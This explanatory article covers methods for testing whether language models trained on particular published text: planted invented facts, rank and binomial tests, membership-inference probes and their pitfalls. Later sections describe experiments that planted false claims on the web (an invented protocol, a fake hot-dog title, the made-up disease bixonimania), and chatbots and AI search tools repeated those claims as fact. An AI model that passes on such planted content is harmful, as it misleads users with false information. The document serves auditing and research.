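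Cui and colleagues treat scores below about −1.7 as significant at the 5% level, which is correct if the control losses follow a bell curve. They found this roughly true for their facts, but it may not hold for every list. In a sentence about food, a few countries such as France and Italy might have far lower losses than the rest. If five of 50 countries score below −1.7 in a model that wasn't trained on the text, the false alarm rate is 10%. The tester can check for this by counting the controls that score below the threshold.

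Wei and colleagues, whose study of random strings inspired this test, avoid the problem by calculating p-values from ranks. They use z-scores to describe the strength of a signal. The planted string often had a lower loss than every alternative they sampled, and in those cases its rank doesn't show how large the gap was.

Tests that assume a particular distribution can also raise more false alarms than their stated rate. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) found this across many random draws when they applied Rastogi and colleagues' method, which relies on a t-test, to models that had never trained on the marked data. The rank test is therefore the safer basis for a claim, and the z-score is a useful addition.

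A tester can also reduce the effect of a model's leanings by subtracting an older model's loss on the same sentence. If France is an easy guess for both models, the subtraction removes much of its advantage. Ranking these differences is still a valid test, as long as the older model was trained before the pages went online.

### Counting right answers

A chat window shows no losses, but the tester can still count right answers. With *n* dishes and a chance rate of *c* for each, the probability that luck alone produces *x* or more right answers is:

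P(*X* ≥ *x*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *c*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *c*)<sup>*n* − *i*</sup>, summed from *i* = *x* to *n*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* dishes out of *n*. Suppose a planter has published 40 dishes, each with a country drawn from 20 options, and a model gets nine right. By chance, the model would get 40 × 1/20 = 2 right on average. The probability of getting nine or more right is about 0.00013, or one in 7,700.

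Far fewer right answers would still count as evidence:

| Right answers out of 40 | Probability of doing at least this well by luck |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.138 |
| 5 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.014 |
| 7 | 0.0034 |
| 8 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.00013 |

So five right answers are enough at the 5% level, and seven at the 1% level. A tester who tries ten models should use a stricter threshold, because at 5% each the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40%. Dividing the 5% by ten gives 0.5% per model, which again takes seven right answers.

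Longer lists greatly reduce the number of right answers needed for significance. With 50 countries instead of 20, three right answers out of 40 are significant at the 5% level. With only two options per dish, the model would need 26.

The excess defined earlier, *E*<sub>r</sub>, is the score on published dishes minus the score on withheld ones. The known chance rate is a better baseline for deciding whether a single model carries the text. Suppose the model gets nine of 40 published dishes right and two of 40 withheld ones. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two such scores, gives a p-value of 0.024, about 180 times as high as the binomial result. The p-value is higher because Fisher's test has to allow for luck in both scores, while the binomial test uses a chance rate that the random draw set in advance.

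Before planting, it also helps to know how likely the test is to succeed. The next table gives this probability, assuming that a model can answer for a certain share of all such dishes and has a 1-in-20 chance of guessing each of the rest correctly.

| Share of dishes the model can answer | Chance of at least 5 right out of 40 | Chance of at least 7 right out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 9% |
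| 10% | 71% | 36% |
| 15% | 91% | 67% |
| 20% | 98% | 88% |

A planter who expects models to learn only one dish in ten should therefore publish more than 40 dishes. With 100 dishes, ten right answers are significant at the 5% level, and a model that can answer a tenth of the dishes would get at least ten right 93% of the time.

Asking about more attributes of each dish also helps, but less than inventing more dishes. If none of the pages about a dish reached the training data, the model can only guess at all four of its attributes.

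### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What the tester can measure | Suitable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Loss on any text | Rank test and z-score, with ranks added up across dishes; question test |
| Interface with token probabilities | Loss on supplied text, or at least the probability of each country as the start of an answer | Rank test; question test |
| Chat only | The text of the answers | Question test; ranking countries by how often they appear in repeated answers |

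Some services in the middle row return probabilities only for text the model itself writes, so the tester can't obtain the loss on a planted sentence. The tester may still be able to ask a question and compare the probabilities of different countries as the first word of the answer, if the service reports enough of them. Huang and colleagues note that developers of closed models such as Anthropic's Claude don't offer access to next-token predictions at all.

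A test can be much weaker without the model's token probabilities. In one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on test questions that contained a hidden statistical pattern. A test that used the model's token predictions found the pattern with a median p-value of about 0.000000008. A test for the same pattern in the model's generated text gave 0.36, which is not evidence of the pattern.

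An experiment by Carlini and colleagues shows why the gap can be so large. They inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into the training data of a small model. The planted number then ranked first among the billion possible nine-digit numbers. But the model's most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a user who let the model finish the sentence would have missed the planted number.

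They found a similar gap in Smart Compose, Google's tool for suggesting how to finish sentences in emails. A phrase they had inserted 10,000 times became about a thousand times as likely as a random alternative, but was still an unlikely suggestion. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) also compares the probabilities of candidate codes, because this can reveal slight memorisation when generated answers show none.

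Huang and colleagues developed a method that needs only generated text. They pick 250 pairs of words at random and have a model edit a dataset so that the words in each pair appear together more often. To test another model, they ask it 20,000 times to write a question, and check whether the chosen pairs appear together more often than the others. The test detected the training in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% level. However, the models had just been fine-tuned on the edited questions for three passes, so the result doesn't show that such a faint pattern would survive among trillions of tokens of pretraining data. For text on the open web, asking directly about an invented dish looks more promising.

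### Wording the questions

The basic question should be open and short, such as "Which country does this dish come from?" It shouldn't contain the planted answer, partly because the developer may keep the conversation and train on it.

Yes-or-no questions can also mislead, because a model that tends to agree will say yes to "Is it from Argentina?" whether or not it was trained on the pages. *The Future of Facts* (2026) deals with this by adding control questions. For example, it trains a model on an invented drug for an invented disease, then also asks whether the drug cures malaria. A planter would have to ask about all 20 countries for each dish to get a fair comparison, so an open question is easier.

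Trying more than one kind of question is still worthwhile. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained small models to answer questions about real facts falsely, and they did so on all 55 test prompts. But when the study reversed the questions, the larger model gave the true answer to 10 of 11. It also chose the truth on 9 of 11 multiple-choice questions. A tester who used only those formats would have concluded that the training had mostly failed. The gap between formats may be smaller for an invented dish, because the model has no true answer to give instead.

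Asking about each dish in several wordings can inflate the score if the tester counts a dish as right when any of the answers is right. With five wordings, a model that names five different countries has a 5-in-20 chance on every dish. Guessing would then produce an average of ten right answers out of 40 instead of two, so a score of nine would be no better than guessing. The tester can avoid this by taking the most common answer for each dish, with a rule for ties, or by analysing each wording separately under a stricter threshold.

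### Asking the same question repeatedly

Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. But 100 answers about one dish aren't 100 independent pieces of evidence. If a model that wasn't trained on the pages happens to favour Argentina, it may give that answer all 100 times. The chance that the planter's computer also picked Argentina is still 1 in 20.

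Cui and colleagues allowed for this when they asked their tuned model about each attribute 100 times. They scored the answers against the true attributes, then repeatedly against randomly chosen ones. The score for the true attributes was 15.78 standard deviations above the average for the random ones. This figure shouldn't be converted to a p-value using a normal distribution, because most random combinations probably scored close to zero. But the comparison is sound, since every score used the same answers.

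The same rank test can be used through a chat window. Suppose the planted country is Argentina, and of 100 answers, 40 name France, 25 name Argentina and fewer name any other country. Argentina then ranks second out of 20, whereas a test that counted only the most common answer would record a failure. The tester can add up the ranks across dishes, as with losses. Most countries will never appear in the answers, and each of these should be given the average of the remaining ranks so that the expected rank stays at 10.5.

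None of this requires the answers to be independent of each other. Huang and colleagues prove the same for their own test. It holds for any model and any way of generating text because it relies only on the randomness of the original draw.

### Refusals and invented answers

Many models will respond that they've never heard of the dish, and others will make up a country. Neither response can raise the false alarm rate, but a model can give the first one even if it has memorized the planted text.

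The prompt strongly influences which of these happens. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) analysed 42,845 answers from 12 open models and counted those with invented citations. How much post-training changed that count depended on the prompt, and this dependence was the largest effect in the study. The tester therefore needs to use identical prompts for published and unpublished dishes.

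A tester can ask an open question first and then, in a new conversation, ask the model to pick the most likely country from the full list of 20, even if it has to guess. The list doesn't reveal the planted answer, because the other 19 countries are on it too. Shuffling the list each time prevents a preference for the first option from always favouring the same country.

If refusals remain, the tester can count them as wrong or leave them out. Suppose a model refuses to answer questions on 30 of 40 dishes and gets five of the other ten right. Counting all 40 gives a p-value of 0.048, while counting only the ten gives about 0.00006. Both rules are valid, because the refusals of a model that was never trained on the text can't depend on the draw, but the tester must choose one in advance.

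The prompt should ask for exactly one country, and the scoring rules should mark answers that name several as wrong, because they make several guesses. Searching for the word "Argentina" isn't enough to score an answer, since a model might write that the dish resembles a pie from Argentina but comes from Chile. It is safer to have a person or another model that doesn't know the planted country write down which country each answer gives. A short program can then compare those countries with the record.

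### When the score is no better than chance

Two right answers out of 40 are what chance predicts, but they don't show that the model learned nothing. A model that knew the answers for a tenth of all such dishes would score two or less about 6% of the time, so the tester can be fairly confident that the tested model's share is not much higher, at least for these questions. The test would often miss a smaller share. A score at chance also doesn't rule out that the pages were in the training data, as the *Hubble* experiments showed.

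Another possibility is that the questions don't work. The model may refuse anything unfamiliar, or may be poor at recalling rare facts of any kind. To check, the tester needs a positive control, something the test ought to find. Oren and colleagues built theirs by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data that included ten known test sets. Their test detected every set that appeared at least ten times in the data, which showed that it worked before they tried it on other people's models.

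An outsider can't add anything to a commercial model's training data, but can ask about obscure true facts that are probably in it already. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) uses real but uncommon facts, such as the capital of Nauru, to test whether a change to a model makes it refuse genuine questions. It also includes real places whose names resemble invented ones, such as Vanuatu.

Both countries are far better known than any planted dish. A closer match would be a real local dish or village festival that appears on about as many web pages as each planted dish, and that was already on those pages well before the training cutoff. Forty of these, with questions in the same form, would make a reasonable set. The score on them is only a rough guide, because nobody drew the answers at random. A real dish's name often hints at its country, so the tester should choose names that offer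 few clues.

If the model correctly answers 25 of the 40 questions about obscure true facts but only two of the 40 about planted dishes, the test can evidently detect rare facts in this model. Most likely, too few of the planted pages reached the training data, or none did. If the model correctly answers only three of the true questions, the test can't detect rare facts in it, and the low score on the planted dishes is almost no evidence of whether the model trained on them.

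## Membership inference on text published without controls

Most people who wonder whether a model was trained on their writing did not choose any of the text at random. For example, a food writer who posted 300 real recipes between 2015 and 2019, and withheld no alternative versions, can't use the rank test because her wording wasn't picked at random from a list of alternatives. She has to use membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data.

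### How the probes work

The simplest probe measures the model's loss on a recipe and predicts that the model trained on it if the loss is below a threshold. But loss also depends on how predictable the recipe is. "Preheat the oven to 180 degrees" has a low loss in almost any model, because thousands of other recipes contain the same line.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested this probe along with four others that try to correct for predictability. One divides the loss by the size of the text after compression, since repetitive text is both easy to compress and easy to predict. Another compares the loss on the text with the average loss on slightly altered copies. A third subtracts the loss of a second model, called the reference model:

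score(*x*) = *L*<sub>model</sub>(*x*) − *L*<sub>reference</sub>(*x*)

A strongly negative score means that the tested model predicts the recipe much better than the reference model does, which could be a sign that it trained on the recipe. The reference model should predict this kind of text well without having trained on the recipe itself. Such a model is hard to find when every developer crawls the same web, and most of the reference models that Duan and colleagues tried did poorly.

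The last of the four, Min-K%, averages the negative log-probabilities of only the *k*% of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. For a 200-token recipe and a *k* of 20, that is 40 tokens. Even in a recipe the model wasn't trained on, most words are easy to predict, but a few are not, such as "sumac" where "salt" was more likely. Training on the recipe should raise the probabilities of those few words.

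All five need token probabilities. For models that return only text, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, give the model the first half of a text and have it write the rest, usually 50 times. They then compare each continuation with the real second half:

coverage = (tokens of the real second half that lie in a shared run of at least *L* tokens) / (all tokens of the real second half)

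If *L* is 9 or less and a continuation shares runs of 15 and 9 tokens with a 120-token second half, the coverage is 24/120, or 0.2. One way to combine the 50 results is to take the highest, since a model is unlikely to reproduce much of an unseen text by accident.

DE-COP, which Duarte and colleagues introduced in 2024, also works through a chat window. Another model paraphrases a passage three times, and the tested model has to pick the original out of the four versions. It answers 24 questions per passage, one for each possible order of the options. A model that trained on the passage should pick the original more than a quarter of the time. But a model that didn't train on it might do so too, because a person wrote the original and a machine wrote the other three. Rastogi and colleagues found that the two can often be distinguished using simple word counts.

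The writer can't tell much from any of these scores until she compares them with the scores of similar texts that the model didn't train on.

### Comparison texts from a later date

Text published after a model's training cutoff is the obvious choice for examples the model did not train on, and two research teams used it in 2023. One reported an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Wikipedia excerpts, and 0.88 for GPT-3 on books. At least ten new probes followed, and their inventors tested them on the same or similar collections.

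Duan and colleagues made a better comparison using the Pythia models, which were trained on all of a public dataset called the Pile except a randomly chosen held-out part. The training and held-out texts therefore come from the same sources and years. Except on computer code from GitHub, no probe reached an AUC of 0.6 on any Pythia model, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters.

They then replaced the held-out Wikipedia articles with articles created in August 2023 or later. These are the results for the largest model:

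| Probe | AUC with held-out articles from the same period | AUC with articles from August 2023 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Loss divided by compressed size | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Altered copies | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The model is the same in both columns, so its memory of the old articles can't explain the difference. The newer articles were less similar to the training data. On average, 13.9% of their seven-word runs appeared in it, compared with over 30% for the held-out articles from the same period. Duan and colleagues couldn't recreate the earlier experiments exactly, so they left open whether dates fully explain those experiments' high scores.

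In their survey *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), the group behind the copyright traps, separated the supposed training texts from the later ones without using a language model. They trained a simple classifier on word counts. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on the Wikipedia excerpts and 0.94 on the books, better than the probes had done with access to a model. On Wikipedia the most useful words were years such as 2014 and 2023. In the books they included fragments of contractions such as "didn't", because the formatting differed between the two sets of texts.

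Matching the groups by year of first publication didn't solve the problem. An earlier study led by Meeus compared two groups of books from Project Gutenberg, a free e-book library, that were first published in similar years between 1850 and 1910. Word counts still separated the two groups almost perfectly, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the beginning and end of its files. When Meeus and colleagues cut off the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.89.

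The food writer would have the same problem if she compared her old recipes with ones she wrote in 2026. If the new ones mention air fryers and the old ones don't, a probe could separate the two groups whether or not the model had trained on any of her work. She can check for this by running a word-count classifier on the two groups. A high score would make the comparison invalid, but a score near 0.5 wouldn't show that it was valid, because a language model may pick up differences that word counts miss.

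Newer probes haven't done much better on properly randomised texts. Meeus and colleagues tried five recent ones on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and found none significantly better than chance. *CheckMIABench* (2026) uses Pythia models saved partway through training to compare texts each model had already trained on with texts that came later in the same run. No probe had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

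These models are small by current standards, and they trained on most texts only once or twice. Duan and colleagues found that the probes tend to work better on larger models, and better still when training repeats the same data many times. A famous recipe that hundreds of sites have copied may therefore be detectable in a large commercial model, but these results give little reason to expect that an ordinary blog post would be.

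The probes are also sensitive to small edits. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in a training text with a random one, the probes rarely classified the result as training data. The writer should therefore test the exact wording she published, since the probes might not detect a draft saved on her laptop even if the model trained on the published version.

### Why the false-positive rate stays unknown

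Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that even if she found comparison texts that no classifier could tell from her own, she couldn't prove that the model had trained on her recipes. A convincing test needs a known false-positive rate, which is how often it would flag a model that had not trained on them. To measure that rate, she would have to retrain the model many times without her recipes, which an outsider can't do.

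The probe's false positive rate on other texts can differ from its rate on the text being tested. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary text on which a model that wasn't trained on it has a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on how its training happened to go. The loss on every comparison text is always 1. A tester who treats any loss below 0.5 as proof of training would get no false positives on the comparison texts, but would get one for half of the models that weren't trained on the imaginary text. Real cases are presumably less extreme, but one of the writer's recipes could easily have a low loss because it resembles a widely copied recipe that the model did train on.

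Researchers have suggested two ways to make the comparison fairer. One is to compare texts from just before the training cutoff with texts from just after it. In an earlier study, Meeus and colleagues compared scientific papers from one month on either side of a model's cutoff, and simple classifiers could no longer tell the two groups apart. But the developer may have collected the papers long before the official cutoff, in which case neither group was in the training data. Some developers also add newer text later, so the model may have been trained on some of the second group. The method doesn't work for recipes from 2015 to 2019, which were published years before the cutoff of any current model.

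The other suggestion, from Maini and colleagues, is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. But a final version is usually more polished than a draft, so a model may predict it better even if it never trained on either. Other sites may also have quoted the published recipe, as with the web pages about Harry Potter.

Zhang and colleagues set a standard of proof that a judge might want. Someone who is only curious can still treat a high membership inference score as a hint that the model was trained on the text, but can't determine how strong that hint is.

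### When the developer rewrites the text first

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, examine membership inference when the developer wants to avoid detection. They imagine a dispute in which a prosecutor has a text and can query the model, the accused developer may have paraphrased the text before training on it, and a judge has to decide without seeing the training data.

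To test whether the probes would help the judge, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on texts from five sources, including Wikipedia and scientific papers. They then repeated this with paraphrases of the same texts, written by three commercial models. For each passage, they kept whichever of three candidate paraphrases best combined similar meaning with different wording. In every case, the probes received the original texts.

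This setup favours the probes, since the model trained on the texts three times at the very end of its training. Before fine-tuning, the probes were at chance, and so was a word-count classifier, which suggests that the comparison texts were fair. With LoRA fine-tuning, which saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights, the average AUC for the five sources was between 0.66 and 0.69. Training on paraphrases lowered it to between 0.56 and 0.60. The reference-model probe was the strongest, but its AUC also fell, for example from 0.90 to 0.75 on Wikipedia.

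An average also doesn't show how few training texts can be identified when false positives must be rare. With the threshold set to wrongly flag only 1% of the comparison texts, the probes detected an average of about 5% of the original training texts, and about 2% after paraphrasing.

Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, made training texts easier to detect. The AUC stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 even with paraphrased training texts. Ertan and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for a court, because paraphrasing shifts the scores and nobody can tell the judge where to set the threshold. That seems right for a single text, though an AUC of 0.8 is well above chance.

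They also had other models grade answers to questions about the content. Models trained on paraphrases scored 52.8 on average, compared with 49.5 for those trained on the originals and 47.8 before fine-tuning. So the models seem to have learned the content at least as well from the paraphrases, although all three scores are close.

This matters even when a developer has nothing to hide. A recipe rewritten the way Olmo 3's mathematical pages were would be just as hard to detect from its original wording.

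Ertan and colleagues point out that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 copyright case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions and didn't consider any technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

### Comparing OpenAI's releases

Hallinan and colleagues ran their coverage probe on several OpenAI releases, so their results are the closest of these to a study of persistence. They used two sets of Wikipedia texts. In the first, they compared articles from before 2017 with different articles written after 1 March 2024. In the second, they compared article summaries from the end of 2016 with versions of the same summaries from 2024 or later.

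| Release | AUC with different, later articles | AUC with later versions of the same articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The first column suggests that the newer models retain more of the old text than GPT-3.5 did, and the second suggests slightly less. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer models such as GPT-4o are harder to probe, possibly because of better privacy protection. The second column fits that conclusion, but differences in training dates could also explain it. The GPT-3.5 models have a training cutoff in 2021 and the others in late 2023. Wikipedia articles change gradually, so the newer models probably trained on versions closer to those of 2024, which would make the "unseen" versions look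 familiar. Anyone tracking a text across releases with this probe could find a rise or a fall depending on the comparison texts.

DE-COP scored close to chance on these Wikipedia texts. On the book collection, it reached 0.84 and 0.85 for the two GPT-3.5 Turbo models, but word counts alone reached 0.94 there.

In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) applied DE-COP to 34 paywalled books from O'Reilly Media, the technical publisher that Tim O'Reilly founded. GPT-4o scored an AUC of 0.82 on the paywalled text, while GPT-4o mini scored about 0.5. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised the freely available parts of the books better than the paywalled ones. The researchers take these results as evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on paywalled books.

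The book study acknowledges that changes in language over time could bias the scores, so it compares models with the same training cutoff. If dates alone explained the result, GPT-4o mini should presumably have scored well too. This check is sensible, but it assumes that a small model responds to differences in date as strongly as a large one. In the table above, GPT-4o scored 0.83 and GPT-4o mini 0.73 with later articles, although they have the same cutoff and tied at 0.55 on matched versions. That was a different probe, and the larger model may really remember more, but the gap shows why the small model's low score doesn't rule out dates as the explanation for the larger model's high one. The book study gives good reason to ask OpenAI what it trained on, but it doesn't establish how likely the same scores would be if OpenAI had used none of these books.

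### Shuffling and pooling

A few authors can make their own controls after publication. If someone has published a list in an arbitrary order, any other order was equally likely, so shuffled copies of the list can replace the withheld versions. Oren and colleagues use this to detect whether a model trained on a set of test questions. A model that has memorised the file should assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders.

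They split the list into shorter stretches, for example 50 stretches of 20 questions each. For each stretch they calculate:

*s* = log *P*(published order) − average of log *P*(shuffled orders)

If the model never trained on the file, *s* should average zero over the stretches, however easy or dated the questions are. A t-test then shows whether the average is higher than chance would explain. The comparison avoids the problem of dates because both sides use the same questions.

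In a model that Oren and colleagues trained themselves, the test became reliable when the training data contained about four copies of a file, but it could not reliably detect a single copy. They also checked four public models for eight well-known test sets and found little sign that the models had been trained on them. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for one test set in Mistral-7B, and they caution that this is borderline after allowing for the number of tests.

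The method needs token probabilities and a text whose order is arbitrary, which rules out a novel or an alphabetical glossary. It also won't work on the food writer's 300 recipes if each is on its own page, because a developer will usually store the pages as separate documents and mix them with everything else. If she posted 500 kitchen tips on a single page in no particular order, she could test that page.

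Pooling many documents can also make a weak probe more informative. Suppose training improves a probe's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. That difference is useless for judging one recipe, with an AUC of about 0.53. But comparing the average scores of 1,000 training texts and 1,000 comparison texts would give a p-value of about 0.013, and with 5,000 of each the evidence would be overwhelming.

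Pooling many texts also amplifies differences in date or style. If mentions of air fryers shift the score by a tenth of a standard deviation, 5,000 recipes will produce a highly significant result in a model that never trained on any of them. Pooling doesn't correct a biased comparison. It worked for Rastogi and colleagues because they had chosen at random which paraphrase of each question to publish.

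### What the author can still do

For the few models with open training data, the writer can skip the probes and search the data for her recipes. For the others, her best chance of strong evidence is verbatim recall. If a short prompt gets the model to write out several sentences of an unusual recipe word for word, coincidence is a poor explanation. Zhang and colleagues put this as a rough bound:

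false-positive rate ≲ (number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible continuations)

The bound assumes that all the continuations are about equally likely beforehand. Fifty tokens of original prose have an enormous number of plausible continuations, so a chance match is very unlikely even after thousands of prompts. A standard list of pancake ingredients has few, so reproducing it is weak evidence that the model was trained on the recipe. Even when a match is unlikely to be chance, the model may have learned the recipe from somebody else's copy. Failure to extract the text is also only weak evidence that it was absent from the training data.

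She can add the missing randomness to anything she publishes from now on. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving each article a random nine-digit number. She could later rank the model's loss on that number against its loss on other numbers. She could also write two equally good introductions to each new recipe, publish one chosen by coin toss, and keep the other private. With 300 recipes, a model that never trained on them should have a lower loss on the published version about 150 times, and the chance of 165 or more is below 5%. If she expects to have only a chat window, which doesn't show loss, she can plant an invented dish.

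Watermarking, which biases a text towards a secret, randomly chosen set of words, is less practical for a food blogger. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected a watermark when 5% of the training text carried it, and no food blog makes up 5% of a commercial model's training data.

A recipe writer can reissue her old recipes with new introductions chosen at random. A positive result would show that a later model had trained on the reissued pages or on copies of them, but not whether earlier models had trained on the originals.

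## Ruling out live search and second-hand copies

A chatbot that searches the web can name the right country for every published dish and do no better than chance on the withheld ones, even if its model never trained on a planted page. Withheld controls rule out lucky guesses, but not live search. They also can't show whether a model learned from the planted pages or from someone else's copy.

### An invented protocol in ten search tools

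Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, measured how quickly planted text turns up in AI search tools, chatbots that fetch web pages and link to them in their answers. They invented the Cactus Gravity Protocol, a fictional method for reducing bubbles in spacecraft fuel tanks, and gave it details that nobody could guess, such as the report number SOFDI-WP-2026-0371 and a claimed 94.7% reduction in bubbles.

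Before posting anything, the researchers asked ten tools about the protocol, and two of the researchers independently judged whether any answer made a specific claim about it. They required that fewer than 5% of the tools give such an answer, which with ten tools means none. They also checked that the planted details didn't appear in ordinary web searches.

In April 2026 they posted articles about the protocol from ordinary accounts on nine sites, including Medium and YouTube. They chose these sites because the tools already cited them. They then asked every tool the same five questions each day for a week, and eight of the ten tools linked to at least one of the articles. Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, did so on the first day, while ChatGPT took at least three days.

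The next table counts each tool's answers from the first day on which it linked to an article until the end of the week.

| Tool | Answers | With a link to an article | With a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 32 | 30 | 17 |
| Doubao | 35 | 30 | 23 |
| Wenxin | 25 | 16 | 12 |
| Google AI | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Kimi | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| Perplexity | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Yuanbao | 5 | 5 | 0 |
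| All eight | 205 | 129 | 66 |

(Search Engine Journal points out that the study doesn't specify which Google product "Google AI" refers to.)

Overall, 63% of these answers linked to an article and 32% contained a planted detail. The gap was wider for an invented keyboard, where 31 of 85 answers had a link and four had a detail. The gap nearly disappeared when Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten other invented things, including a snack shop and a theme park. Of those 2,100 answers, 680 had a link and 604 had a detail.

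A chatbot may have searched the web even if its answer contains no planted details. In 13 answers, Perplexity linked to the articles but repeated none of their details. An answer can also contain details from a web page without linking to it, so a missing link doesn't rule out a search either.

Training is very unlikely to explain any of this, because crawling, filtering, training and release would all have had to happen within days. By comparison, JoyAI-LLM Flash came out about six months after its Common Crawl data ended.

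In an even faster case from the same study, Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. The firm put 13 posts online within 28 minutes. An hour later, Doubao linked to one of them and repeated its planted details. Doubao probably found the post through live search, since no developer is known to crawl a page and release a model trained on it within an hour.

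### A hot-dog champion within a day

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest he had made up. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim as fact within 24 hours.

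Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the planted claim. This is not evidence of a difference in training, since no model could have trained on the page by then. Claude may not have searched the web, or may have found the page and rejected it.

The trick may have worked so well partly because hardly anyone searches for this topic, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes, so the page had little competition. The same is true of an invented dish. A planter chooses a name that appears nowhere else so that no model can already know it, but this also makes the planted pages the only useful search results.

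Search tools may find the pages even on an obscure site, as they did when Germain used a personal website with little traffic. In a test by Liu and colleagues, the tools linked to none of 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site within a week, but those posts were about a real travel destination, so the tools had other pages to link to.

### Bixonimania

The bixonimania case is harder to interpret because it took two years. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, invented the condition with her team. It supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people exposed to too much blue light from screens.

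Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how the team planted the fake disease in two posts on the blogging site Medium and two preprints, which are papers that haven't been peer reviewed. The first post appeared in March 2024, and the preprints followed on 26 April and 6 May. The name of the preprints' lead author translates as "lying loser," and at least one of the preprints stated that it was entirely made up.

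Chatbots were already repeating claims about bixonimania in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot, then part of the Bing search engine, called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition." Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions that only described eyelid discolouration from blue light. Answers to the second kind are better evidence that the chatbot had drawn on the planted text, since it's very unlikely to come up with the word "bixonimania" by itself.

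In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other conditions and mentioned her screen time. She planned the experiment around Common Crawl and describes the result as her text getting into language models, but she also notes that chatbots now read the live web.

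Live search is a much more likely explanation than training for April 2024, because the first blog post was at most six weeks old and the second preprint didn't exist yet. The OpenAI models that Hallinan and colleagues compared, including GPT-4, had training cutoffs in late 2023 or earlier.

In November 2024, the medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence in the study presents bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That's plausible, but the effect could have come through search as well as training, since a search tool may also prefer a journal article to a blog post.

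The journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The editor explained in *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026) that the article had three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision. A week later, *Nature* published a feature about the experiment, other outlets covered it, and several chatbots began to describe the disease as fake. The preprint server has since taken down both preprints.

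What a model could have learned about bixonimania in training therefore depends on when its training data ends:

| Training cutoff | What the training data could contain |
|---|---|
| Before March 2024 | Nothing about bixonimania |
| Mid-May to mid-November 2024 | The blog posts, the preprints and any early copies |
| December 2024 to mid-March 2026 | Also the journal article |
| May 2026 or later | Also the retraction and the press coverage |

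A model with a cutoff in September 2024, for example, could only have learned about the disease from the original pages or early copies. If it named bixonimania from a list of symptoms with search switched off, that would be fairly good evidence that it had trained on those pages or copies. Neither magazine reports such a test.

Smithsonian magazine wrote in 2026 that ChatGPT might have suggested the disease "last year." Any such answers could have come from training, since some models had late enough cutoffs by 2025, or equally from search. The magazine doesn't say which model or settings were involved, so we can't tell which.

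The 2026 corrections are also ambiguous. If a model released before April changed its answer, the correction probably came from search or a change by the developer. A newer model could have learned that the disease is fake from news coverage, or even from the preprint itself, which stated that it was made up.

### Checks against live search

The safest way to rule out live search is to download an open model and run it on a computer without an internet connection. For a closed model, the tester can send questions through the developer's API without enabling web search, or use a chat app with search turned off in the settings. Writing "don't search the web" in the prompt isn't enough, because the model may ignore it.

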